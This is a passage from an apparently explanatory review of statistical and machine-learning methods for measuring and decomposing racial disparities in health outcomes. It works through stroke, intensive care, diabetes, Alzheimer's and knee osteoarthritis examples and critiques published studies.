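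The separate colorectal models were still the fairest by one common measure, which compares the share of recurrences missed in each group. They missed 8.3% to 9.5%, compared with 3.1% to 12.0% for the race-neutral model. But the gap narrowed mostly because missed recurrences rose from 3.1% to 8.4% among White patients, while the rate for Black patients stayed at 8.3%. Hispanic patients had fewer missed recurrences, but their model also flagged 85.7% of those whose cancer did not return.

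## Measuring and decomposing racial differences in outcomes

In the colorectal cancer study, the higher recurrence rate among Black patients was mainly a reason to check the models carefully. Researchers studying racial differences investigate the gap itself. They ask how large it is between patients who are otherwise similar, and how much of it comes from late diagnosis and how much from worse treatment.

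### What adjustment does to the question

Suppose a health department finds that 14% of group A and 22% of group B have a stroke within ten years, a gap of eight percentage points. It then divides 1,000 people from each group by income.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with higher incomes | 800 | 500 |
| Strokes among them | 96 (12%) | 85 (17%) |
| People with lower incomes | 200 | 500 |
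| Strokes among them | 44 (22%) | 135 (27%) |
| All strokes | 140 (14%) | 220 (22%) |

Among people with similar incomes, the stroke rate is five points higher in group B than in group A. The department still needs to know the full eight-point gap when it plans stroke care, because that gap includes all of group B's additional strokes. If more people in group B have low incomes because employers discriminate against them, the other three points are part of the harm that discrimination does.

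In a study of race and stroke, epidemiologists call income a mediator if race affects income and income affects stroke, and a confounder if income is associated with both race and stroke but race does not affect it. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* points out that socioeconomic position can be either, depending on when researchers measure it. A family's position when a child is born reflects earlier history, so it may be a confounder. An adult's income also reflects how schools and employers have treated that person, so adjusting for it may remove part of what the researchers want to measure. Adjusting for income alone can also remove too little, because people with the same income may differ greatly in wealth, and that difference remains in the "race effect".

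An adjustment that shrinks a racial gap can be a study's most useful result, because it can help identify a source of the disparity rather than show that the disparity is small. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* describes a comparison of Black and White patients after emergency surgery. The gap in outcomes was much smaller when the researchers adjusted for the hospital and other patient characteristics as well as age and sex. They concluded that the hospitals were an important source of the disparity and that improving hospital quality might reduce it.

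Some definitions of disparity include an adjustment. The US Institute of Medicine counts a difference in the quality of care as a disparity only if patients' health and clinical needs do not account for it. Under this definition, a difference in heart surgery rates is not a disparity if one group has more surgery because more of its members need it. Researchers studying health outcomes might not want to make the same adjustment, because the greater need may itself be unjust.

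### Dividing the gap

Once researchers have measured a racial gap in an outcome, they can divide it into parts. The best-known method, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, separates differences between racial groups in how common a risk factor is from differences in the outcome among people who have the same risk factor.

Suppose the health department looks at hypertension instead of income and that, unlike in the earlier stroke example, hypertension carries a higher risk in group B.

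| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with hypertension | 20% | 40% |
| Stroke risk without hypertension | 10% | 10% |
| Stroke risk with hypertension | 30% | 40% |
| Overall stroke risk | 14% | 22% |

Let p be the share of a group with hypertension and d the extra risk among people who have it, which is 20 points in group A and 30 in group B. Because the risk without hypertension is the same in both groups, the gap is p_B × d_B − p_A × d_A. There are two equally correct ways to divide it:

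gap = (p_B − p_A) × d_A + p_B × (d_B − d_A)

gap = (p_B − p_A) × d_B + p_A × (d_B − d_A)

| Rates used to value the difference in hypertension | Part from more hypertension | Part from higher risk with hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's | 0.2 × 20 = 4 points | 0.4 × 10 = 4 points |
| Group B's | 0.2 × 30 = 6 points | 0.2 × 10 = 2 points |

Group B's higher rate of hypertension accounts for half the gap by one calculation and three quarters by the other. The two-point difference between the columns exists only because group B has both more hypertension and a higher risk from it. Some analysts report those two points separately, as an interaction. Others average the two calculations, which attributes five points to the difference in hypertension rates and three to the difference in risk, but those figures don't correspond to any change anyone could make.

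It is better to choose based on what the department plans to do. If hypertension causes the extra strokes, a programme that cut its prevalence in group B to 20%, without changing anyone's treatment, would lower the group's stroke risk by six points. A programme that made hypertension no more dangerous in group B than in group A would lower the risk by four points. Together they would lower it by eight points, which is the whole gap, rather than ten, because people who no longer had hypertension would not benefit from better treatment for it.

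Analysts often call the part that comes from differences in risk factors "explained" and the rest "unexplained", which readers may take to mean discrimination. In this example, the unexplained part could reflect later diagnosis, weaker treatment or another disease that the department did not record. Dividing it further can give results that depend on how the analyst codes the data. With group A's rates as the reference, the unexplained part is four points. If the analyst codes hypertension as 1 and its absence as 0, hypertension accounts for all four. If the codes are reversed, the model's baseline accounts for +10 points and hypertension status for −6, although the patients are the same.

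The "explained" part need not be causal either, for much the same reasons Westreich and Greenland gave about regression coefficients. Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* that these methods usually treat every variable alike. For example, a model that includes kidney damage may attribute strokes caused by hypertension to kidney damage.

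A decomposition based only on averages can also miss differences in who within each group gets a treatment. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (Yu and Elwert, 2023) shows that outcomes can differ even when two groups have the same treatment rate and the same average benefit. Suppose a drug would lower stroke risk by 20 percentage points for half the people in each group and do nothing for the rest. Half of each group gets the drug. If group A's doctors give it only to the people it would help, the group's stroke rate falls by 10 points. If group B's doctors give it out at random, that group's rate falls by only 5. Giving the drug to more people in group B would be a poor way to close this gap, because the gap comes from how doctors choose whom to treat.

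### Is race a cause?

Calling the whole eight-point gap "the effect of race" raises again the dispute over whether something has a definable effect if no experiment can change it. An effect is usually a comparison between what happens to a person under one condition and what would have happened to them under another. With race, it isn't clear what the other condition would be. We could imagine a 60-year-old Black woman becoming White this morning, being born White, or her family having become White several generations ago. Her income, neighbourhood and medical history would differ in each case, and so might her risk of stroke. Benmarhnia and colleagues observe that the common advice to design every observational study as an imitation of an ideal randomised trial implicitly rules out race as an exposure.

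Pearl, a computer scientist, argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that the slogan "no causation without manipulation" has become a dogma and discouraged researchers from calling sex or race a cause. His alternative is the structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes. The effect of race is then the change in the outcome that the equations produce when a researcher changes the value of race and leaves the other equations as they are. This effect has a definite value only within the model, so researchers who disagree about what race includes will write different equations and get different effects.

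The weaker reading of the race coefficient that VanderWeele and Robinson proposed avoids much of the dispute, because it changes people's early circumstances and not their race. They extend it to mediators such as adult socioeconomic status. In the stroke example, the mediator is hypertension. Let Y* be the outcome that people in group B would have if hypertension were as common among them as it is in group A. Then

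gap = [E(Y | B) − E(Y* | B)] + [E(Y* | B) − E(Y | A)]

where E is the average. The first bracket is the part of the gap that the change would remove, and the second is the part that would remain. Group B's stroke risk would fall from 22% to 16%, while group A's would stay at 14%, so the change would remove six points and leave two.

This is the same as the split that uses group B's rates, but it requires a causal claim about hypertension. Suppose people in group B with hypertension also smoke more, and smoking accounts for 10 of their 30 points of extra risk. Cutting hypertension would then remove only four points of the gap and leave four. Researchers therefore have to measure smoking, though they don't have to say what it would mean to change anyone's race.

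In *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research*, Bell, Blackson and colleagues (2025) question whether such comparisons describe racism properly. They mainly criticize asking what would happen if Black people were White, because this treats racism as something that only Black people are exposed to, with White people as an untreated control group. They argue that racism also gives White people unfair advantages, so White people's health does not show what anyone's health would be without racism.

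They prefer decomposition, which estimates what would happen if Black people had the same conditions as White people, but they consider it incomplete. They cite evidence that the least educated White Americans have more wealth than the most educated Black Americans. Equalising education would therefore not equalise its benefits. They recommend letting the relation between a risk factor and the outcome vary by race, as in the stroke example. They also call for studies within one racial group, such as comparing Black Americans by skin tone or by how long they have lived in the United States. Researchers can use these studies to learn what harms Black people's health without treating White people as the standard, but not to measure gaps between racial groups.

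### Saying which differences are acceptable

Researchers who agree about causes may still disagree about which differences are unfair. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) proposed that researchers make this judgement explicit by naming their "allowable" covariates, the variables whose differences between groups they consider acceptable.

Jackson and colleagues explain the method with patients who have hypertension. The outcome is whether a patient's blood pressure is still too high at follow-up, and the possible remedy is stronger treatment, such as a higher dose or an additional drug. Researchers sort the other variables into three kinds:

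| Kind of variable | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Allowable for the outcome | Age, sex | Compare patients who are alike in these respects |
| Allowable for the intervention | Blood pressure at the start | Decide who should get stronger treatment |
| Non-allowable | Neighbourhood disadvantage | Remove confounding, but never excuse a difference |

If a is a combination of age and sex, the disparity is

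Σ P(a) × [E(Y | B, a) − E(Y | A, a)]

where P(a) is the share of people with that combination in a standard population, the same for both groups. Neighbourhood doesn't appear in the formula, so any difference in blood pressure control that arises from neighbourhood remains part of the disparity. The researchers still need to measure neighbourhood if it affects both who gets stronger treatment and whose blood pressure falls. Otherwise, they may misjudge what the treatment does.

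The choice can decide whether anyone notices unequal treatment. Here are invented figures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with very high blood pressure | 25% | 50% |
| Share of them who get stronger treatment | 60% | 50% |
| Share of other patients who get it | 20% | 10% |
| All patients who get it | 30% | 30% |

A standard decomposition compares the two groups' overall treatment rates, which are both 30%, so there is no difference to equalise. But at the same blood pressure, patients in group B are ten percentage points less likely to get stronger treatment. With Jackson's method, researchers could estimate how much the disparity in blood pressure control would shrink if doctors gave stronger treatment to patients in group B as often as to patients in group A with the same blood pressure. This would raise the treatment rate in group B to 40%. If the researchers also counted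 neighbourhood as allowable for the intervention, they would leave in place any difference in treatment that arises from where patients live. Two teams could therefore report different results from the same data, but readers could see the value judgement behind each.

To make the causal claim clear, Jackson and colleagues imagine a two-stage study. Researchers first choose people from each group so that age and sex are balanced, without assigning anyone a race. They then randomly assign people in each group to either usual care or care under the new treatment rule. Real records can replace this imagined study only under several assumptions. Both groups must include people with the relevant ages and blood pressures, some patients in group B must already receive each treatment at issue, and no unmeasured factor may influence both treatment and outcome. The last assumption is usually the hardest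 to defend. If doctors give stronger treatment to patients who seem likely to take their pills, and the records don't include that judgment, the estimated benefit of treatment will be too high.

Most of the 2026 paper is about calculation. Many earlier methods need a statistical model of how treatment is distributed among patients, which is difficult to get right when treatment is a dose or a combination of several things. Jackson and colleagues introduce "bridging" estimators, which avoid this model by using specially constructed samples. They also introduce estimators that still approach the correct answer in large samples when some of their component models are wrong, and checks for the weights used in the calculations. None of these methods can correct for unrecorded confounders.

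### Many groups and many hospitals

These decompositions compare two groups at a time, which becomes unwieldy with four racial groups and a dozen hospitals. *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the total variance of an outcome. The paper applies this method to which US women with cervical cancer received brachytherapy, a form of internal radiation that is the preferred treatment for locally advanced disease. The women came from four racial and ethnic groups and 11 regional cancer registries.

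Average differences between registries accounted for 3.7% to 5.3% of the variance, depending on the statistical model. In the model with fixed effects for race and registry, racial differences within registries accounted for 0.21%, and racial differences in where women received care accounted for 0.17%. Racial differences in the effect of registry added 1.5% in that model and less in the others. The researchers concluded that racial inequality in who received the treatment was minimal.

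That conclusion is stronger than the figures support, because a large gap in treatment rates can account for only a small share of the variance. The total variance was 0.231. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of the patients and is ten percentage points less likely than everyone else to get brachytherapy. The variance between groups is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009, or 0.39% of the total, which is about the same as the two racial components combined. The actual gaps may be smaller and spread over several groups, but checking this would require the treatment rates.

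The order of adjustment also affects the decomposition. Yu and colleagues first adjusted for age, marital status, income, cancer stage, year of diagnosis and whether the patient lived in a metropolitan area. If Black women are less likely to get brachytherapy because doctors find their cancer later, that difference counts as part of the patient's medical and social profile rather than as a racial difference. The researchers acknowledge that putting race first would give a different decomposition. They chose their order because the convention is to compare hospitals on similar patients.

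### Intensive care in Australia and Boston

The largest study of this kind, *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), examines deaths in hospital among almost 1.1 million people admitted to intensive care. It shows both what a decomposition can reveal and how much the results depend on assumptions. The Australian data cover 1,035,890 patients, 38,736 of them Indigenous, at 181 hospitals between 2018 and 2024. The US data cover 38,844 Black and White patients, 4,640 of them Black, at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019.

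Judging by death rates alone, Indigenous patients in Australia did slightly worse than other patients (7.9% died, compared with 7.5%), and Black patients in Boston did slightly better than White patients (6.9% died, compared with 7.7%).

Plečko and colleagues then divided each gap into three parts. The confounded part comes from age, sex and, in Australia, the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. They assume that race is correlated with these variables but does not affect them. The indirect part comes from the patient's condition on arrival, including diagnosis, severity of illness and whether the admission was planned. The direct part is the remainder, the difference in deaths that would result if minority patients kept their own background and condition on arrival but otherwise had the same risk as majority patients.

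The table gives each part in percentage points. A positive number means that it favours minority patients.

| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded part | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Indirect part | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct part | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total: majority death rate minus minority death rate | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The total differences in outcomes have opposite signs in Australia and Boston, but each component has the same sign in both places. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, and younger patients are less likely to die. But minority patients also arrived in worse condition. In Australia, 69% of Indigenous patients were admitted for medical reasons rather than surgery, compared with 45% of other patients. In Boston, the figures were 75% for minority patients and 60% for others. Medical and unplanned admissions are riskier, and minority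 patients had higher rates of both even after accounting for age. They also had worse long-term health.

The direct part of the difference is surprising because patients from the minority group were more likely to survive than other patients of the same age and sex with the same recorded condition. This apparent protection was concentrated in medical admissions.

Plečko and colleagues doubt that the apparent protection has a biological cause. Indigenous Australians and Black Americans have very different ancestries, and a biological advantage would probably also help surgical patients. Unmeasured poverty also seems an unlikely cause. Poverty usually makes survival worse, so accounting for it more fully would probably make the apparent protection larger.

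Their explanation is that if minority patients have less access to a family doctor, illnesses that could have been treated early may become serious enough for intensive care. Majority patients with the same illnesses might recover at home, so only the sickest of them would reach intensive care. Minority patients in intensive care would then be less ill on average than majority patients with similar records.

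Here is how this could happen with pneumonia, using invented figures for 100,000 people in each group.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases in intensive care (deaths) | 100 (40) | 160 (64) |
| Milder cases in intensive care (deaths) | 100 (10) | 400 (40) |
| Death rate among patients | 25% | 19% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 50 | 104 |

Severe cases have a 40% risk of death and milder cases a 10% risk, regardless of race. If the records don't separate severe cases from milder ones, being in the minority appears to protect patients, even though the minority has twice as many deaths in the whole population. The comparison is misleading because race affects who enters the data, which is called a selection effect.

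### Does selection explain the result?

The Australian database covers 98% of the country's intensive care units, so Plečko and colleagues could compare admissions with the population. Indigenous people were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely after planned surgery. They then divided patients into 12 groups by age and type of admission. The direct effect tended to be more protective in groups where Indigenous people had a greater excess of admissions (correlation 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.68).

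This supports the explanation only weakly, because a correlation of 0.45 means that differences in admission account for about a fifth of the variation in the direct effect across the 12 sets. Excess admissions also don't show that the extra patients are less ill. If severe pneumonia were three times as common among Indigenous people, admissions would triple but the average patient would be just as sick. Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how common each disease was. They also had no population figures for the Boston hospital, so they could test this part of the explanation only in Australia.

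Emergency surgery fits this pattern less well. Indigenous people also had many more of these admissions, yet the researchers report a pronounced protective effect only for medical patients. Almost anyone with a ruptured appendix may go to hospital, which would reduce selection, but the study did not test this.

In both countries, minority patients who survived their hospital stay were also more likely to return to intensive care, and the difference was largest in the sets of patients where the protective effect was strongest. This could be due to poor access to care after discharge, or to better survival itself, if more of the frail minority patients live long enough to come back.

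A later study, *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026), partly addresses these problems. It followed 249,958 Australian intensive care patients for up to 180 days. The direct effect still favoured Indigenous patients and grew for about 50 days before levelling off, so deaths soon after discharge can't fully explain it. The indirect effect also grew, to nearly three percentage points against Indigenous patients by day 50. The raw gap in survival was close to zero after 80 days because these effects and the benefit of being younger largely cancelled out.

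For readmissions, Plečko had to account for patients who died before they could return. The direct effect again suggested more readmissions among Indigenous patients, but it was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The patients came from the same database as the first study, in years that study also covered, so the results don't independently confirm its findings.

The decomposition's assumptions are a more basic problem. The direct part is an effect of race only if no unmeasured difference between the groups affects survival among patients with the same recorded background and condition. Under the selection explanation, there is such a difference, because minority patients are less ill than their records suggest. If that explanation is correct, the 0.5 and 1.0 points are at least partly errors in measuring illness and not a benefit of belonging to a minority. Plečko and colleagues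 call the protection apparent and warn that the sign of an effect does not show whether a group suffers discrimination.

Their treatment of age is also questionable. They count it as a background variable that race does not affect, but they say that minority patients are probably younger on admission because of poor long-term health or lack of primary care. If so, age at admission is partly a mediator. In Australia, it also reflects the younger Indigenous population. If all the background variables counted as mediators, the confounded part would disappear and the indirect part would shrink from −2.7 to −0.9 points in Australia and from −1.3 to −0.2 in Boston. The direct part would stay the same, because it is already calculated by comparing patients with the same background and condition.

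Plečko names genetic variation and remoteness as other unmeasured factors that could matter. People in remote areas are more likely to be Indigenous, and they may also arrive sicker and get less care after discharge. Recorded race is a smaller concern. Indigenous status was missing for 58,788 Australian patients (5.4%), but filling in the missing values with statistical estimates barely changed the results. That check does not cover patients whose status was recorded incorrectly.

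The figures on admissions depend less on these assumptions than the direct effect does. Plečko and colleagues used the admission figures to map Australia, comparing Indigenous and non-Indigenous rates of admission to intensive care, adjusted for age. In one part of Outback Western Australia, Indigenous people were ten times as likely to be admitted. The researchers propose using the map to find places where primary care is failing. A health service could start with the map, but would need to check local rates of disease and access to doctors before deciding what to change.

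## Comparing risk factors between racial groups with machine learning

In their study of intensive care, Plečko and colleagues first decided which variables were background and which mediated the relationship between race and survival. Machine-learning studies of racial differences often make fewer such decisions and use many more inputs, such as a hundred words from doctors' notes or the million pixels of an X-ray. Some researchers train one model for everyone and average its SHAP values by race. Others train a separate model for each racial group and compare the inputs that each model relies on. Less commonly, researchers train a model on a new label and test whether its predictions account for a racial gap that an older measure left unexplained.

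### Averaging one model's SHAP values by race

*Explainable machine learning for health disparities* (Kambara, Chukka and colleagues, 2025) studied type 2 diabetes in the All of Us research programme. The study had records for 198,950 volunteers who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or White, and trained three kinds of model to identify who had diabetes. The paper gives most detail for a random forest, which had an AUC of 0.858. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs.

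Kambara and colleagues state that their models did not include self-identified race and ethnicity. They count 22 inputs, although their table of participants lists only 21. The inputs were blood tests, body measurements, age, sex, family history, smoking, drinking, mental health, income and education.

The researchers calculated each input's SHAP value for 8,811 people they had kept out of training, then averaged the values within each racial group. A SHAP value is the number of points by which an input raises or lowers a person's predicted risk. The table's first two rows cover all 198,950 volunteers, and the rest cover the random forest's test group.

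| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 41,527 | 42,942 | 114,481 |
| Share with diabetes | 31.7% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| Average predicted risk | 41.5% | 38.7% | 29.9% |
| Contribution of income (points) | +2.6 | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| Contribution of education | +1.5 | +1.9 | −0.7 |
| Contribution of waist size | +2.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Contribution of haemoglobin | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

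The average predicted risk is 11.6 points higher for Black participants than for White participants. Income accounts for 3.8 of those points, waist size for 3.1, education for 2.2 and haemoglobin for 1.9. The gap between Hispanic and White participants is 8.8 points, of which income accounts for 3.5, education for 2.6 and waist size for only 0.5.

These figures are easiest to interpret in a model that is a plain weighted sum. If an input has weight b, the difference between two groups' average SHAP values is

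b × (average input in group B − average input in group A)

which is the "explained" part of a decomposition, with one weight for everybody. Income contributes so much because White participants averaged 5.2 on a nine-step income scale and Black participants averaged 2.5. A random forest can follow more complicated patterns. But without race as an input, as in the stroke example, its SHAP values can't show that a low income or a large waist does more harm in one racial group than in another.

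The ranking of inputs also depends on how researchers average the SHAP values. Kambara and colleagues averaged the absolute values, and waist size came first in all three groups. With the signs kept, waist size averages only −0.4 points among Hispanic participants, because increases for some people cancel decreases for others. The most useful input for predicting who has diabetes within a group can therefore contribute almost nothing to the gap between groups.

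SHAP values always add up to the gap in predictions, so they never leave an unexplained remainder. Suppose access to healthy food affects diabetes but nobody recorded it. SHAP would attribute some of its effect to correlated inputs such as income, and the rest would be missing from the predictions. Researchers would notice the missing part only by comparing each group's predicted risk with its actual rate of diabetes. Income and education also overlap, so if the researchers had left out education, the figure for income would probably have been higher, even with the same income data.

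Kambara and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP values may reflect correlations rather than causes. This caveat applies to their suggestion that high haemoglobin may protect against diabetes. Their label is a diagnosis already in the record, and diabetes can lower haemoglobin by damaging the kidneys. The model would find the same association whether the diabetes or the low haemoglobin came first.

In the full cohort, 19.6% of White participants had a recorded family history of diabetes, compared with 9.3% of Black participants, even though diabetes was more common among the Black participants themselves. Uneven recording is a likely reason, and Zink and colleagues found the same problem with family history of colorectal cancer. A model that uses these records without correction will underestimate how many Black participants have a family history of diabetes.

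### Who has a complete record

The random forest could use only people with no missing data, which left 44,056 of the 198,950 volunteers, or 22%. Kambara and colleagues report that this exclusion substantially raised the prevalence of diabetes among Black and Hispanic participants. For each group, the forest's average prediction is about ten percentage points above that group's prevalence in the full cohort. The remaining participants were also older on average, by 2.6 years for White participants and 5.2 years for Hispanic participants.

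Doctors order more tests for people who are ill, so this kind of shift is unsurprising. Suppose 27.6% of Hispanic volunteers have diabetes, and that 30% of those with diabetes but only 18% of those without it have complete records. Then 39% of the volunteers with complete records would have diabetes, which is close to the forest's average prediction.

Kambara and colleagues reply that the relative gaps between groups stayed comparable to those in the US population. The predictions broadly support this, since Black participants' risk is 1.4 times White participants' risk in the forest and 1.5 times in the full cohort. But a stable gap doesn't guarantee that each risk factor's contribution is stable. If poor people without diabetes rarely get a full set of tests, the complete records will overrepresent poor people with diabetes, and low income will look more dangerous than it is.

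The other two models provide a partial check, because they accept missing values and used the full cohort. Their SHAP values correlated with the forest's, and they ranked the inputs similarly. But models of this type can also learn from which values are missing, so a doctor's decision not to order a blood test may itself affect the prediction. A better check would give more weight to complete records from the kinds of people who seldom have them, then test whether the contributions of income and education change.

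### Training a separate model for each group

In *Early prediction of Alzheimer’s disease using longitudinal electronic health records*, Li, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used separate models to study the notes of US military veterans. They identified 61,537 patients with Alzheimer's disease and matched each with up to four patients without dementia who were similar in age, sex, race and ethnicity, healthcare use, other illnesses and neighbourhood deprivation.

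Clinicians and other experts chose 122 keywords for possible signs of dementia. The researchers counted these words in each patient's notes and trained random forests to predict a diagnosis from the counts. They then trained separate forests for Black and White patients and listed the most important words for each group.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with Alzheimer's | 49,537 | 6,839 |
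| Matched patients without dementia | 192,430 | 24,217 |
| AUC ten years before diagnosis | 0.579 | 0.564 |
| AUC one day before diagnosis | 0.862 | 0.867 |
| Distinctive word in the top ten | pain | getting lost |
| Distinctive words in the top 20 | affect, memory | delusions, incontinence |

In clinical use, "affect" means the emotion a person shows. The word lists come from the models for one day before diagnosis. The two models' AUCs differ by 0.005, which could easily be chance. If the researchers tested each model on a fifth of its group, as in their main analysis, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 0.014.

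As with the separate models for bowel growths, the lists may differ by chance. Li and colleagues tested differences in AUC for statistical significance but describe no such test for the rankings. If "pain" had a true importance of 0.030 and "hearing" had 0.029, and each estimate varied between samples with a standard deviation of 0.003, the two words would swap places in about two samples out of five. A word can also drop out of the top ten by moving from tenth place to eleventh.

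The smaller number of Black patients makes their list less reliable. To see how much this matters, the researchers could draw many random sets of 6,839 White patients with their matched controls, train a model on each set, and count how often "getting lost" enters the top ten. They could also shuffle the race labels between matched sets and retrain both models many times to measure how much the lists differ when race has nothing to do with them. If the real lists differed no more than the shuffled ones, the difference would need no explanation beyond chance.

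Another useful test would be to apply each group's model to the other group. If the model trained on White patients had an AUC of about 0.867 among Black patients, its list of risk factors would be about as informative for them as the list from their own model.

If the difference between the lists remained after these tests, it could still come from the way clinicians write. The keyword search treated "good mood" and "mood dysphoric" alike, and counted "denies confusion" as a mention of confusion. It also included copied text and templates. If clinics that treat many Black veterans used a dementia form with a question about getting lost, for example, the phrase would identify patients whom doctors already suspected of having dementia, whatever their answer. Researchers could check for this by comparing the same type of note for Black and White patients at the same medical centre. They could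 also ask readers who don't know a patient's race to mark whether each symptom was present.

Black patients may also be diagnosed at a later stage. Delusions, incontinence and getting lost are more common in advanced dementia, so they would appear on the list of any group whose disease was diagnosed later. The Hispanic patients' list also fits this explanation, with distinctive words that included "getting lost", "wandering", "delusion" and "incontinence". Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic people may be reluctant to seek help for cognitive problems because of discrimination in healthcare. Many notes contain scores from standard memory tests, which the researchers excluded from the models. Comparing patients with the same score at diagnosis would show whether the symptoms still differed by race.

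Later diagnosis fits the words in the notes better than a difference in the disease itself, although the study can't confirm it. Showing that Alzheimer's takes a different course in Black patients would require evidence from outside the notes, such as brain scans and identical interviews for everyone. The diagnoses came from codes in the records, and these codes are usually based on symptoms, not biological tests.

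Li and colleagues matched patients with Alzheimer's to patients of the same race from similarly deprived neighbourhoods, so their models also can't show why the disease is more common in some racial groups or how much deprivation contributes.

### Training on a new label

In knee osteoarthritis, the knee joint deteriorates. Radiologists usually use X-rays to rate its severity on a scale from 0 to 4, called the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Researchers had mostly attributed the extra pain to factors outside the knee, such as stress.

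*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) examines a 2021 study that tested another possibility, that the radiologist's grade misses something in the knee. The study's researchers trained a neural network on X-rays, using patients' own pain reports as the main label instead of the grade. The pain score runs from 0 to 100 and comes from a questionnaire about activities such as straightening the knee. The data covered 4,172 patients, and the researchers kept 1,295 of them out of training.

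For those 1,295 patients, they measured the gap in pain between Black patients and everyone else, nearly all of whom were White. They then measured it among patients with the same grade, and again among patients with the same score from the network.

| Comparison | Gap in pain (points) | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 | |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% |
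| Patients with the same network score | 6.1 | 43% |

The network's score accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did (95% confidence interval, 3.2 to 11.8). It also accounted for twice as much of the gap by income and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education, according to slides about the study from the National Academies. The slides include the argument that if an image of the knee predicts pain, then the pain is in the knee.

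That reasoning is incomplete, because an X-ray can predict pain without showing its source. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on such shortcuts in medical imaging, mentions models that identified collapsed lungs from chest drains, which are part of the treatment. The knee network might have used race, since Gichoya and colleagues found that models can recognise a patient's race from several kinds of X-ray. A network that identified race perfectly and predicted only each group's average pain would account for the whole 10.6 points without finding any damage.

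The knee researchers checked for this. Their score predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and among other patients, and it remained a strong predictor after they adjusted for race, income and education. The score must therefore contain more than race, but it could still contain some information about race, and that could account for part of the 43%.

Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it couldn't learn that signs of being Black go with more pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but mixed samples accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers attribute this difference to the diversity of the data, from which the networks may have learned about kinds of damage that are more common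 in Black patients. But only the networks trained on mixed data could have learned a racial shortcut, which could also explain the difference. To separate the two explanations, researchers could subtract each racial group's average pain from its patients' labels before training, so that guessing race would no longer help the network.

Grote and Keeling object more generally that the study assumes the causes are in the knee without giving a causal explanation. This is a little harsh, since the researchers set out to compare two hypotheses. But they couldn't identify the features that the network used, so nobody can yet examine those features for damage or treat them. Grote and Keeling also mention physically demanding jobs as a possible social source of the disparity. Heavy work can damage a knee, so pain may both come from the knee and have a social cause.

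The remaining 57% of the gap remains unexplained. It may come from stress or other conditions outside the knee, or from soft tissue that barely shows on an X-ray. Outside reaction to the knee study, summarised in UNC School of Medicine's *Drs Amanda Nelson Kelli Allen comment on a study*, emphasised psychological and social factors such as the stress of systemic racism. The study did not measure these factors, but its results do not rule them out.

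### Later evidence on knees

Later studies are relevant to the same question but do not repeat the experiment. *Are There Racial Disparities in Knee Symptoms and Articular Cartilage Damage* compared Black and White patients who were about to have surgery on a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, modest disparities remained in pain, knee function and cartilage damage. This gives some support to the idea that part of the gap in pain has a physical cause.

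*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used clustering, a method that needs no labels, to sort 20,030 patients from Emory's health system into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain scores and other illnesses. The clearest racial difference was in a group with moderate X-ray grades but severe pain, at a median of about 8 out of 10. This group included half of the Black patients and 24% of the White patients.

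Patients in the severe-pain group got knee replacements more slowly than those in an older group with worse X-rays, even after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race. The Emory data confirm that pain often doesn't match grade, and that the mismatch is more common among Black patients. The reason can't be determined from these data, because severity was again measured by the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, this time estimated by a neural network, and the grade may understate the damage in the knees of patients whose pain seems too great.

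The answer could affect who gets surgery. The 2021 researchers simulated using their own score instead of the grade to decide which painful knees were damaged enough to replace. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The meniscus study cites evidence that surgeons' recommendations for knee replacement don't seem to depend on race, but that Black patients are less likely to consider the operation and expect less from it. A better score might therefore make more Black patients eligible without closing the racial gap in surgery rates.

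### Testing whether a risk factor differs by race

Researchers who want to know whether a risk factor works differently in two racial groups should test that directly, with an interaction term. For one keyword in the Alzheimer's notes, the model would be

log odds of disease = a + bK + cG + dKG

where K is 1 if the word appears in a patient's notes and G is 1 if the patient is Black. The word's association with the disease is b for White patients and b + d for Black patients, so d is the difference between them. Li and colleagues matched patients by race, which prevents them from estimating c, but they could still estimate d.

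A word's importance can differ between racial groups even when d is zero. Suppose "getting lost" appears in the notes of 60% of Black patients with Alzheimer's and 40% of Black patients without it, compared with 20% of White patients with Alzheimer's and 10% of White patients without it. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the word in the notes of patients with and without Alzheimer's, is 2.25 in both racial groups. The word would still be more useful to a random forest for Black patients, because it appears in more of their notes and separates more of the patients with Alzheimer's from those without it.

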